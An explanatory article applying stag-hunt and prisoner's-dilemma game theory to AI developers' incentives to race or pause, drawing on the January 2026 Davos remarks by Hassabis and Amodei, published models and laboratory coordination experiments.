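# Coordination failure in technology races: why AI developers who prefer caution may race anyway

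## The stag hunt and why the safe choice tends to win

A coordination failure happens when several parties settle on an outcome they all like less than another they could have reached and kept. Economists use the idea to explain bank runs, and scholars of international relations use it to explain arms races. In a race to build a powerful and possibly dangerous technology, such as advanced AI, every developer may prefer that all of them slow down but still work at full speed because it doubts the others would slow down. The simplest model of this is the stag hunt, or assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do and prefers the safe choice if they don't.

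The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Rousseau imagined a party of early humans out to catch a deer. Each understood that he had to stay at his post, but if a hare came within reach he would chase it, even if the others lost the deer as a result. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, added the assumptions that turn the story into a game. A hunter can catch a hare whatever the others do, but nobody can catch a deer alone, and a share of the deer is worth much more than a hare. Skyrms found the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where one man's rowing is wasted if the other rests.

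Hunters need more than foresight to catch the deer, although Rousseau blamed their failure on a lack of it. His early humans "were perfect strangers to foresight", in the English text of SparkNotes' *The Second Part*. But a hunter who thinks carefully about what the others will do, and suspects that they are wondering the same about him, may have more reason to take the hare than one who never thought about it.

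### Pausing and racing

Suppose two companies are developing AI. Each must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause (stop development) or race (develop at full speed). The first number in each cell is the developer's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

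Each payoff combines profit, standing and the risk of a disaster. If both developers pause, safety work has time to catch up and neither loses ground, so each gets 4. A lone racer gains a lead but is exposed to the danger it creates, so it gets 3. If both race, they split the market and face the greatest danger, and each gets 2. A lone pauser gets 0 because it loses its place and what its rival builds can still harm it. People dispute whether real AI developers have payoffs like these.

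An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. It is an equilibrium for both companies to pause, because a company that raced alone would drop from 4 to 3. It is also an equilibrium for both to race, because a company that paused alone would drop from 2 to 0.

In a 1988 book on how players choose among equilibria, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the two considerations that pull a player in different directions. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for every player than any other equilibrium, as both pausing is here. It is risk-dominant if players reach it more easily when they are unsure what the others will do. To compare two equilibria, we multiply together what each player would lose by switching while the other does not, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A company that leaves the joint pause loses 1, which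 gives a product of 1 × 1 = 1. A company that leaves the joint race loses 2, which gives 2 × 2 = 4, so the race is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, a quicker way to find the risk-dominant choice is to see which has the higher average payoff against a rival who decides by tossing a coin. Pausing averages 2 and racing averages 2.5.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the rival pauses. The expected payoff is 4*p* from pausing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. Pausing is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or when *p* is above two thirds. This is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of others cooperating that makes cooperating worthwhile. A developer that puts the chance of its rival pausing at 60% will race, even though it prefers a joint pause to every other outcome and thinks the rival will probably pause.

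The threshold depends on the loss from pausing when the rival races, which is 2 − 0 = 2, and the loss from racing when the rival pauses, which is 4 − 3 = 1. It equals the first loss divided by the sum of both, 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. In Skyrms's version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a shared deer is worth 4 and a lone deer hunter gets nothing, so the hunters need slightly more confidence in each other, with a threshold of three quarters.

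"Safe" can mean safe from exploitation or safe from technological disaster. Game theorists mean the first when they speak of the "safe choice" in a stag hunt. Racing is safe in that sense, because a company that races gets at least 2 whatever its rival does, but it can also make a disaster more likely. The joint pause carries the least risk of disaster, but it requires both companies to stop, whereas a company can protect itself from exploitation by its own decision to race.

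The same trap can also make each player wait when joint deployment is the better outcome. *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which most language learners will pay to join an online conversation platform only if enough others do.

### Prisoner's dilemma and deadlock

Raising the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 5 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff might be that high if the first company to reach a breakthrough takes the whole market. If its rival pauses, a company now gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If its rival races, it still gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Each company therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither raced than if both did. Trust doesn't help, because even a company certain that its rival would pause would do better by racing.

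The change is gradual. The trust threshold is 80% when the lone racer's payoff is 3.5, and it reaches 100% when the payoff is 4. A stag hunt with a strong temptation can therefore look much like a prisoner's dilemma from outside, with everybody racing and regretting it. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who used the stag hunt to model arms races, reported that theorists of arms-race spirals expected about equally bad results from both games. The remedies still differ, because good evidence about the rival can be enough in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

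A third possibility is deadlock. If two companies see little danger in the technology and much to lose from delay, a joint pause might be worth only 1 to each of them, instead of the 4 in the original table. Both would then rather race together, for 2 each, than pause together. They have no coordination problem to solve, and neither would want a treaty to pause. An outsider who thinks they are reckless would have to change their minds about the danger or give them some other reason to stop.

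Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. Skyrms showed this with a strategy he called Trigger, in which a player cooperates until betrayed and retaliates ever after. In the version of the table where the lone racer gets 5, if each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another, two Trigger players pause every time and can expect a total of 10 each. A company that always races against a Trigger player gets 5 once and then 2 a round, for an expected total of 8, while the Trigger player gets 3. Two companies that always race get 5 each. With these totals, each company wants to play Trigger if the other does and to race if the other races. The threshold is one half, so Trigger is the better choice only when the other company is more likely than not to play it. The prospect of future dealings therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain, and as Skyrms put it,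 the problem of cooperation has become the problem of trust. The argument also depends on later rounds, because a betrayed company could not retaliate if one round had settled the race for good.

### One racer among many

Most races have more than two entrants. Suppose a company has four rivals, and a single racer spoils the pause for everyone who has stopped. The company still gets 4 if all five pause, 0 if it pauses while any rival races, 3 if it races alone, and 2 if it races alongside any of them. The threshold is still two thirds, but it now applies to the chance that all four rivals pause.

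Suppose the company thinks each of its four rivals is 90% likely to pause, and treats their decisions as independent. The chance that all four pause is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.656. That is just below two thirds, so the company races, even though nobody is hostile or especially doubtful. With only three such rivals, the chance would be 0.729 and the company would pause.

Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand people can hardly do so. If any one of a thousand others can ruin the project, a participant who needs to be two-thirds confident that all of them will cooperate would need to be about 99.96% confident in each one.

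This arithmetic depends heavily on the assumptions that rivals decide independently and that a single holdout ends the pause. Either may be wrong. If all four rivals respond to the same public event by pausing together or racing together, the chance of a full pause could be as high as 90%. If a pause can survive one holdout, only three of the four rivals need to pause, and the chance that at least three do is 0.948, well above the threshold. But each company would then be tempted to be the one that races.

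On De Sinopoli and colleagues' platform, people are more likely to join when the group is larger. Staying out is worth 0.6 to a learner. Joining is worth 1 if at least one other person joins and 0 otherwise, and one person in seven is an enthusiast who always joins. When the expected number of participants is above about 6.4, the chance of meeting at least one enthusiast is high enough that everyone undecided joins too. A learner needs only one other person to join, whereas a company that pauses needs every rival to pause, so having more rivals makes a successful pause less likely.

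### Why the worse outcome persists

Once everybody is racing, nobody gains by stopping alone, because universal racing is an equilibrium. Skyrms made the same point about populations that learn from experience. When nearly everyone hunts hare, hunting hare gives the best return, so any process that moves people towards the more rewarding choice will bring the population back to all hunting hare. He concluded that such a population cannot move from hunting hare to hunting stag.

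This explains why companies stay in a race, but not why they would start one. If they all know that a joint pause is better for everyone, they could choose it. Harsanyi and Selten at first thought rational players would do that, and gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995. Jervis blamed irrationality for arms races of this type. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, agreed that it is hard to see why rational governments would arm if everyone knew for certain that the game was a stag hunt. They and several other theorists argue that nobody knows this for certain, and that a very small doubt can be enough to make governments arm.

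One form of doubt concerns the payoffs themselves. In a global game, the payoffs come from a random draw, which each player observes with some error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that when such a game has two players with two choices each, rational players must end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the error shrinks towards zero.

In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) consider two people deciding whether to invest in a project. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays θ if the other person invests and θ − 1 if not. If θ is above 1, investing is better whatever the other does, and if it is below 0, staying out is. In between, the game has two equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Now suppose each investor sees θ with a small private error. An investor who reads exactly 0 knows that the other will stay out on any reading below 0, and that there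 is an even chance the other got such a reading. Her expected payoff from investing is therefore at most minus one half, so she stays out. Since both can work this out, staying out is also the right choice at readings slightly above 0, then at readings slightly above those, and so on.

The same reasoning works downward from 1, because an investor who reads 1 gives the other at least an even chance of investing. The two lines of reasoning meet at one half, so each person invests if her reading is above one half and stays out if it is below, however small the error is. A player's behaviour in the middle of the range therefore depends on extreme cases in which the other player's best choice doesn't depend on hers.

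The companies' table fits this example after some rescaling. Pausing beats racing by 1 if the rival pauses and loses to it by 2 if the rival races. Dividing both by 3 gives a θ of one third, which is below one half, so both companies race. In general, θ is one minus the trust threshold, so companies race when the threshold is above one half and pause when it is below. With many players, Morris and Shin's rule is to act as though every share of the others, from none to all, were equally likely to join. A company with four rivals would then give equal weight to none, one, two, three or four of them pausing, which would put the chance of a full pause at one in five, well below the two-thirds trust threshold.

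Baliga and Sjöström studied uncertainty about a rival's preferences. In their model, almost every government likes mutual restraint best, but a few would arm whatever others did, and no government can tell which kind its rival is. To see the effect in the companies' table, suppose each company gets a bonus from racing, known only to itself and equally likely to be anything from −0.98 to 1.02, which is added to the racing payoffs of 3 and 2. Only the 1% of companies with a bonus above 1 will race regardless. But a 1% chance of facing one of them is enough to make any company with a bonus above 0.97 race, so 2.5% of companies race. That higher chance of facing a racer leads companies with slightly smaller bonuses to race too, which raises the share to 4.75%. The share then rises to 8%, 13%, 21%, 32%, 49% and 75%, and reaches 100% on the tenth step.

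The spiral continues only if companies vary enough in how likely a rival must be to race before they race too. If the other 99% all had the payoffs in the original table, each would race only when the chance of meeting a racer was above one third, and the process would stop at 1%. Baliga and Sjöström call the required spread of types the "multiplier condition". They show that when it holds, an arms race is certain, even if governments that always arm are extremely rare. The outcome therefore depends on how much rivals know about one another's actual stakes, as well as on whether they know that the others would prefer peace.

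Occasional mistakes can favor the safe choice, just as doubts can. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population that plays a game repeatedly. Strategies that do well spread, and players occasionally switch strategy at random. With 30 companies and the payoffs in the table, pausing is the better choice for each company as long as more than about two thirds of the others pause. If all are pausing, roughly ten must switch to racing by mistake at about the same time before the rest follow. If all are racing, roughly twenty must switch to pausing. If mistakes are independent and happen one time in a hundred, each of the ten additional mistakes makes a return to pausing about a hundred times less likely, so the population will spend nearly all its time racing. An outcome that survives rare mistakes in this way is called stochastically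 stable. Peyton Young reached the same conclusion in 1993 with players who respond to incomplete information about past play and sometimes err. An essay by Bokrantz applies Young's model to a stag hunt with the same payoffs used here (4, 3, 2 and 0).

These results concern the very long run, and *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) reviews two of their limits. Glenn Ellison noted that random errors can take an extremely long time to shift a population from one equilibrium to the other. A group that happens to begin with a pause might therefore keep it for longer than any race would last, and a group that begins by racing might never stop. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved that if error rates can differ between states, a suitable choice of rates can make any stable state prevail in the long run. Pausing could therefore prevail if developers made errors much less often during a pause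 than during a race.

*Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* finds that people who learn culturally settle on cooperation more often than people who each form their own beliefs about others.

Skyrms found two other ways for a group to move from hunting hare to hunting deer. In one, everybody deals with a single central player, who reconsiders much less often than the rest. If that player switches to deer, the others will probably follow within two rounds, and over time the group spends about half its days on each kind of hunt. In the other, players can choose their partners. Deer hunters learn to deal with one another and prosper, and the hare hunters gradually copy them. Partner choice is a hopeful result for many kinds of cooperation, but less so for dangerous technology, because careful companies can decline to work with a reckless one but cannot avoid a disaster it causes.

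### Three levers

The arithmetic leaves three things to work on, and the first is trust. If a company raises its estimate of the chance that its rival will pause from 60% to 70%, it crosses the two-thirds threshold and pauses too, even though no payoff has changed. Inspections can raise that estimate. Promises are less effective because, as Baliga and Sjöström explain, drawing on the game theorist Robert Aumann, each player wants the other to hold back regardless of what it plans to do itself. In the table, a company that has already decided to race gets 3 if its rival believes its promises and pauses, and 2 if the rival does not.

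Baliga and Sjöström argue that talk can still carry information because some governments care more than others about knowing what the other side will do. In their model, peaceable governments and the most aggressive ones both profess peace, hoping to keep the other side unarmed. The governments in between mostly want to match the other side. They do better by talking tough, which makes the rival more likely to arm but leaves no doubt about what it will do. This sorting can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero if governments that would arm regardless are rare enough. The historical evidence is mixed. Germany refused the "naval holiday" that Winston Churchill proposed for 1913. In 1935 it agreed with Britain to limit its fleet to 35% of the British fleet, but the German government had no intention of keeping the agreement.

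The second lever is to reduce the lone racer's gain. Fines, liability for damage or the loss of customers could all do this. If the lone racer's payoff falls from 3 to 2, the loss from racing against a rival who pauses rises from 1 to 2, and the threshold drops to one half. Reducing the gain can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which trust cannot do. Any penalty that lowers the lone racer's payoff from 5 to below 4 makes the joint pause an equilibrium.

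The third is a smaller loss for a company that pauses alone. It might keep a guaranteed share of the benefits, or receive help to catch up later. Raising its payoff from 0 to 1 also lowers the threshold to one half. The company with four rivals, which raced when it was 90% confident that each would pause, would now pause as long as its confidence in each stayed above 84%. Raising the payoff above 1 makes pausing the risk-dominant choice between two companies, and small doubts and occasional mistakes then begin to favour pausing.

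## Whether AI developers are in a stag hunt: the Davos statements

In January 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, said publicly that they would like AI to advance more slowly. According to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), they shared a stage on 20 January at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. They discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly every mental task. Hassabis thought it was five to ten years away, and Amodei thought it might take only one or two.

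In the World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis suggested that a "slightly slower pace" than even his own forecast might be good for society, though it would require coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him he could just slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" in which both sides slowed. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, only the competition between him and Hassabis would remain, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out.

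Hassabis went further in another session that week. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, he replied "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. On stage with Hassabis, Amodei spoke about slowing down, not pausing. Transformer and the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, make the two sound closer than they were by quoting Amodei as saying that he "would prefer that" and that it "would be better for the world". The World Economic Forum's transcript and the one in Gee's *Letters #314/315* (2026) both attribute those words to Hassabis, who was agreeing that it would be good if AGI took a little longer.

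### What a sincere statement shows

If both men meant what they said, each ranks a joint slowdown above a joint race, so neither is in a deadlock. But players in a prisoner's dilemma have that ranking too. A prisoner would sign a binding agreement that kept both suspects silent, but if only the other were committed to silence, he would confess.

Hassabis was asked about a pause that would include his own company, so his answer does not show whether AI developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The interviewer would have had to ask whether he would stop if all his rivals had already stopped and could not restart. If he answered truthfully, he would say yes in a stag hunt and no in a prisoner's dilemma.

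Transformer said the executives were in a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone. That is also true of a stag hunt, where nobody hunts the stag alone. Fudenberg and Koh took the same remarks to mean that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which makes this a coordination problem.

Amodei's word "enforceable" weakly suggests a prisoner's dilemma, since players in a stag hunt who trust each other need no enforcement, though a player who doubts his partner might want it. Amodei's confidence about Hassabis suggests a stag hunt. He may see a stag hunt with one rival and a prisoner's dilemma with another.

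The statements were also cheap talk, since they carried no penalty and bound nobody. Hassabis has at least been consistent. He refused to sign a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, objecting that only the signatories would have stopped. Before Davos, he said in an interview for Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that slower progress "may be a good thing".

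### A one-shot test

Which game the companies are in depends on their payoffs. Suppose two companies each choose once, for good, whether to pause or race. A joint pause is worth *S* to each. A company that races alone wins a prize *W*, unless a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Let *d* be the probability of disaster over the whole race if anybody races. Against a rival that pauses, racing is worth (1 − *d*)*W* on average, so pausing is the best reply only if

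(1 − *d*)*W* < *S*.

With a prize of 10 and a joint pause worth 6, *d* must exceed 40%. In general, it must exceed 1 − *S*/*W*, so the threshold depends on what share of the prize a company would keep if everyone paused.

The other outcomes require two more assumptions: a company whose rival wins gets 2 if there is no disaster, and each company has an even chance of winning when both race. If both race, each then has an expected payoff of 6, before accounting for the risk of disaster.

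| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Both pause | Lone racer | Both race | Lone pauser | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 9 | 5.4 | 1.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 30% | 6 | 7 | 4.2 | 1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt | 67% |
| 70% | 6 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | Stag hunt | 29% |

Once the game is a stag hunt, a higher chance of disaster makes a pause easier to reach. A company that puts that chance at 50% will pause only if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will too. At 70%, it needs less than one-third confidence.

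### Why a frightened company still races

In every row of the table, a company whose rival races does better by racing too, because pausing alone doesn't remove the danger the rival has created. At a 50% chance of disaster, the company gets 3 by racing and 1 by pausing. Both figures contain the same factor, 1 − *d*, so racing remains the better choice unless disaster is certain. Racing protects the company here only from exploitation by its rival, and the risk of technological disaster remains.

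This assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which may be wrong if two racers push each other to cut corners. But the added danger would have to be large to make joining the race a mistake. If one racer brings a 50% chance of disaster, the second would have to raise it above 83%. That threshold is lower when the loser gets more, and would be 67% if the loser got 5 instead of 2.

A lone racer may also lose the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries and gives the cautious one some chance of reaching AGI first. If that chance is one in four, the lone racer's average payoff before allowing for danger falls from 10 to 8, and pausing is the best reply to a pause whenever *d* exceeds 25%. Less danger is therefore needed to create a stag hunt when speed does less to improve the odds of winning.

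The report's model subtracts a fixed amount *c* from both countries' payoffs if either accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*, where *A* and *B* are the payoffs from coming first and second and *x* is the cautious country's chance of coming first. With payoffs of 10 and 2 and a one-in-four chance, the left side is 2, so the race becomes a coordination game if *c* is above 2. Despite the report's title, the model allows either game. In both, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

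### The case for a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, answers two writers who think an agreement to stop is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms-control deal on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because each side would have an incentive to race ahead and would fear that others would do so. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence cannot work as it does with nuclear weapons, which a country can hold in reserve for retaliation, because whoever loses the race to AGI has nothing to retaliate with. Ash thought each side would have to race unless the chance of doom was well above 50%.

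The philosopher's model assigns a value of zero to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, a gain to winning the race, and a loss to doom, meaning losing control of the AI. The race becomes a stag hunt when the probability of doom exceeds the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

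These figures come from the same test as before, with a different zero point. If disaster is nine units worse than a joint pause and victory is one unit better, then measuring from disaster makes *S*, the value of the pause, 9 and *W*, the value of victory, 10. The earlier example, with its 40% threshold, describes someone who thinks disaster is only one and a half times as bad as winning is good.

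How bad it is to lose, which is central to Ash's argument, has no effect on whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. It can still affect whether the companies would manage to cooperate, because a worse loss makes trusting the wrong rival more damaging. In the table's 50% row, cutting the loser's payoff from 2 to 0 raises the trust threshold from 67% to 71%.

The post argues that the people in charge take the danger seriously enough, citing estimates of 10% or more from Amodei and Elon Musk, and Hassabis's description of the risk as "definitely non-zero". At 10%, though, the race is a stag hunt only for someone who thinks a joint pause preserves more than nine tenths of the prize. That belief is reasonable for someone who mainly wants the benefits of AI to arrive eventually, but much less so for someone who wants his own company to be first.

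An executive's general estimate of doom is not quite *d* either. The test compares racing with a pause that carries no danger, but the slower pace both men wanted at Davos would still carry some. If careful development has a 10% chance of disaster, the value of a joint slowdown falls from 6 to 5.4, and the danger from racing must exceed 46% before a company would match its rival's restraint.

One reader of the post pointed out that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad, if the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe. The reader doubted that real decision-makers think on that scale, but added that a person might hope fast AI would save him from dying of old age. The philosopher conceded that company heads may well take this into account. A long pause could be worth very little to such a person, even if he greatly feared a disaster.

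The model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In another exchange, the philosopher replied that if a loser's AI can cause one too, pausing may be the best choice at high levels of danger, even against a rival that races. Katzke and Futerman (2024) made a related case about states, calling the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

The essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that AGI is a permanent prisoner's dilemma. On this account, overfishing and climate change also begin as prisoner's dilemmas, but they change as the damage mounts. Overfishing becomes less profitable as fish run out, and fleets that meet year after year can punish cheats. AI capability, by contrast, doesn't run out with use. The first company to reach AGI may end the contest before anyone can punish it, and its rivals may not be able to see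 the danger it creates.

The prize in this argument is lasting security from rivals, most of the wealth that automation creates, and escape from irrelevance. Whether AGI would deliver all this is disputed, but the essay's point is that a company that believes in the prize will race just as hard even if it is wrong about *W*.

But the same holds for danger, since a company that believes, even mistakenly, that it would lose control of its AI has no reason to race alone. The essay concedes that the game moves towards a stag hunt if racers come to expect that they would fail. The word "permanent" is therefore accurate only if beliefs stay as they are. Fudenberg and Koh give another reason for doubt. In their model, a firm races whatever its rival does while the risk is low relative to profits, but once the risk is high, it wants to stop if its rival stops.

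The claim that there are no repeated rounds also matters. Abraham and colleagues studied a version of their game in which AGI might arrive in any round, and each country earns some income until then. Suppose the gain from accelerating alone is 2 and the shared cost is 1, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma, and that a country earns 1 a round when both are cautious, 0.5 when both accelerate, and 1.5 when it alone accelerates. If each threatens to accelerate permanently after a betrayal, they can sustain caution when the chance of AGI in any one round is below 50%. A round lasts as long as it takes to notice a betrayal and respond, so slow detection makes cooperation harder.

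Dasdan (2026) gave a more formal version of the pessimistic case in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. He considered developers who each do better by accelerating, whatever the others do, but who all prefer universal restraint to universal acceleration. He proved that under these two conditions universal acceleration is the only equilibrium, and that everyone would be better off if all showed restraint. The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of a prisoner's dilemma. The dispute is over whether AI development meets the two conditions, and Dasdan argues only that it plausibly does.

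Dasdan defends the first condition by arguing that a developer that accelerates while others hold back gains a decisive lead, while one that holds back as others accelerate becomes obsolete. The second condition is harder to defend, because a developer that expects to win might want a race. He replies that a disaster would strike the winner too, and that nobody can be sure of winning. The strong models released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 suggested that leads were less secure than they had seemed. Even a decisive lead might not last, since rivals could copy or steal the technology.

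These replies strengthen the case for the second condition but weaken the case for the first. With the payoffs in the table, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only when *d* is between 0 and 40%. Dasdan suggests that haste could make the expected value of winning negative. But then a developer whose rivals had all stopped would want to stop too, so accelerating would no longer be its best choice in every case. Short-lived leads have a similar effect because they reduce the prize. If *W* is 8 instead of 10, the upper limit on *d* falls from 40% to 25%. To show that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, one has to argue that the danger is large enough that all developers would be better off if they all stopped, but small enough that a developer would still gain by racing alone.

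### When fast development is better for everyone

A person who sees little danger and large benefits in AI may not regret the race. At Davos, Amodei himself said that AI would help cure cancer and might help eradicate tropical diseases. Slower development would postpone these gains. A pause could also increase the danger later. Hassabis has argued that chips and data centres would keep improving during a long moratorium, so far more people would be able to build dangerous AI when it ended.

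Suppose these costs reduce the value of a joint pause from 6 to 5, with the other payoffs unchanged. Joint racing is worth 6(1 − *d*), which is more than 5 if the chance of disaster is below about 17%. In that range the game is deadlock. Between 17% and 50% it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 50% it is a stag hunt.

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, mutual acceleration is best for both countries only if the shared cost *c* is negative, which they call implausible. But their model assumes that AGI brings the same benefits whether or not the countries hurry, so caution never delays benefits such as cures. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely, and who subtracts the harm of delay from the expected harm of disaster, could well arrive at a negative *c*.

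### Different estimates, different games

Suppose instead that the two companies disagree about the danger. One puts the chance of disaster at 50% and the other at 20%, and a joint pause is still worth 6 to each. The worried company would get 5 from racing alone, so it would pause if the other did. The confident company would get 8 from racing alone, so it races whatever the worried company does. The worried company can foresee this and races too, because by its own estimate it gets 3 if both race and 1 if it pauses alone.

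Both companies still prefer a joint pause to a joint race, and both could truthfully say what Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos. Yet the only equilibrium is for both to race, because the company with prisoner's dilemma payoffs does better by racing whatever the other does, and the company with stag hunt payoffs does better by racing if its rival races. Dasdan gives an example with this structure in correcting an earlier version of his theorem. That version wrongly implied that racing could be the only equilibrium only if it was every player's best choice whatever the others did.

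Trusting the confident company more would only expose the worried company to exploitation. Somebody has to change the confident company's payoffs, for instance with a penalty of more than 2 for racing alone, or persuade it that the danger is above 40%. Even persuasion might not be enough, because if the confident company raised its estimate to 45%, it would be in a stag hunt but would pause only if it was at least 81% sure that the other company would too.

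In practice, neither company knows the other's estimate. The worried company needs to be two-thirds confident that its rival will pause, so it will race if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival puts the danger below 40%. The rival's public statements about doom are some evidence of its estimate, but a company can exaggerate its fears to encourage others to slow down.

Companies may also disagree about whose AI is more dangerous. Suppose each thinks that its own AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and that its rival's has a 50% chance. Each expects 4.5 from a joint race and 6 from a joint pause, but 8 from racing alone, because it trusts its own safety work. They are then in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both sincerely fear the race. Evidence that AI in general is dangerous might only make each more afraid of the other. Each would keep to a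 joint pause only if it were persuaded that its own AI was dangerous too.

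## Laboratory groups that settle on the safe choice

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter sets the payoffs and shows them to everyone, so there is no dispute about which game the players are in. Since about 1990, economists have used such experiments to study how often people in a stag hunt reach the better outcome and what helps them do so. The "safe choice" here protects a player only from exploitation, because none of these experiments includes a technological disaster.

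### The minimum-effort game

In a much-cited experiment, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates play a stag hunt with seven choices instead of two. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the rules and the results. Each student chose a whole number from 1 to 7, representing effort on a joint project, without talking to the others. The payoff in dollars was

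0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest number anyone in the group chose) − 0.10 × (the student's own number).

Any effort above the group's lowest level cost money and earned nothing. If everybody chose 7, each student got $1.30, and if everybody chose 1, each got $0.70. Everybody choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whatever the number, and everybody choosing 7 is the payoff-dominant one.

A student who chose 7 earned $1.30 if everyone else also chose 7, but $0.10 if even one other person chose 1. In a group of 15 where everyone else chose 7, a student who chose 1 gave up $0.60 and cost the other fourteen a total of $16.80.

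Choosing 1 paid $0.70 whatever the others did. A student who chose 7 earned 60 cents more than that if all the others also chose 7, and 60 cents less if anyone chose 1. If she considers only those two choices, her trust threshold is one half, which means she needs at least a 50% chance that everyone else chooses 7. In a group of 15, if the others decide independently, she has to be about 95% confident that each of them will choose 7.

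The students' choices varied widely in the first round. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest number, and the same group played again. From the fourth round on, the lowest number was 1 in all seven groups. In the tenth round, 72% of the students chose 1.

The students understood the game. Some groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing, so nobody could lose by choosing 7. In that version 84% chose 7 in the first round, and 96% did by the fifth. When the experimenters brought the cost back, choices fell again, and within five rounds 84% of the students were choosing 1.

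### Why pairs do better

The same students did far better in pairs. When they kept the same partner, 90% were choosing 7 within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend, so playing in pairs was not enough by itself. A student with a permanent partner can choose 7 for a few rounds, at a cost of at most 60 cents a round, in the hope that the partner will follow, whereas in a group of 15 the other fourteen would all have to follow.

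*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber 2006) collects the results of several experiments with games of this kind. The table shows each group's lowest choice in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
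| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Success falls most steeply between two players and three. Adding a third player raises the confidence needed in each of the others only from 50% to 71%, which doesn't fully explain the drop. Teaching by example may also work much less well when two people have to learn at once. For a race with three to six serious competitors, the rows for those sizes are the closest comparison, although only ten groups of six took part.

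Large groups can hold on to a good outcome if no single member can spoil it. In another set of experiments that Crawford describes, van Huyck and his colleagues paid groups of nine according to the group's median choice instead of its lowest. A higher median paid more, and a student lost money by choosing a number far from it. With a few minor exceptions, these groups settled within ten rounds on their first-round median and didn't climb to the best outcome.

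### Changing the payoffs

The companies in the first section's example had a trust threshold of two thirds. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) reports an experiment with sixteen two-player stag hunts, including one with that threshold. Seventy students at Brown University played all sixteen games in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. In every game, two players who both chose stag got 90 points each and two who both chose hare got 60 each, but the other two payoffs varied. In the game with the two-thirds threshold, a player who chose stag alone got 10 points and their partner, who chose hare, got 65. In the first round of that game 44% of the students chose stag, and in the last round 10% did.

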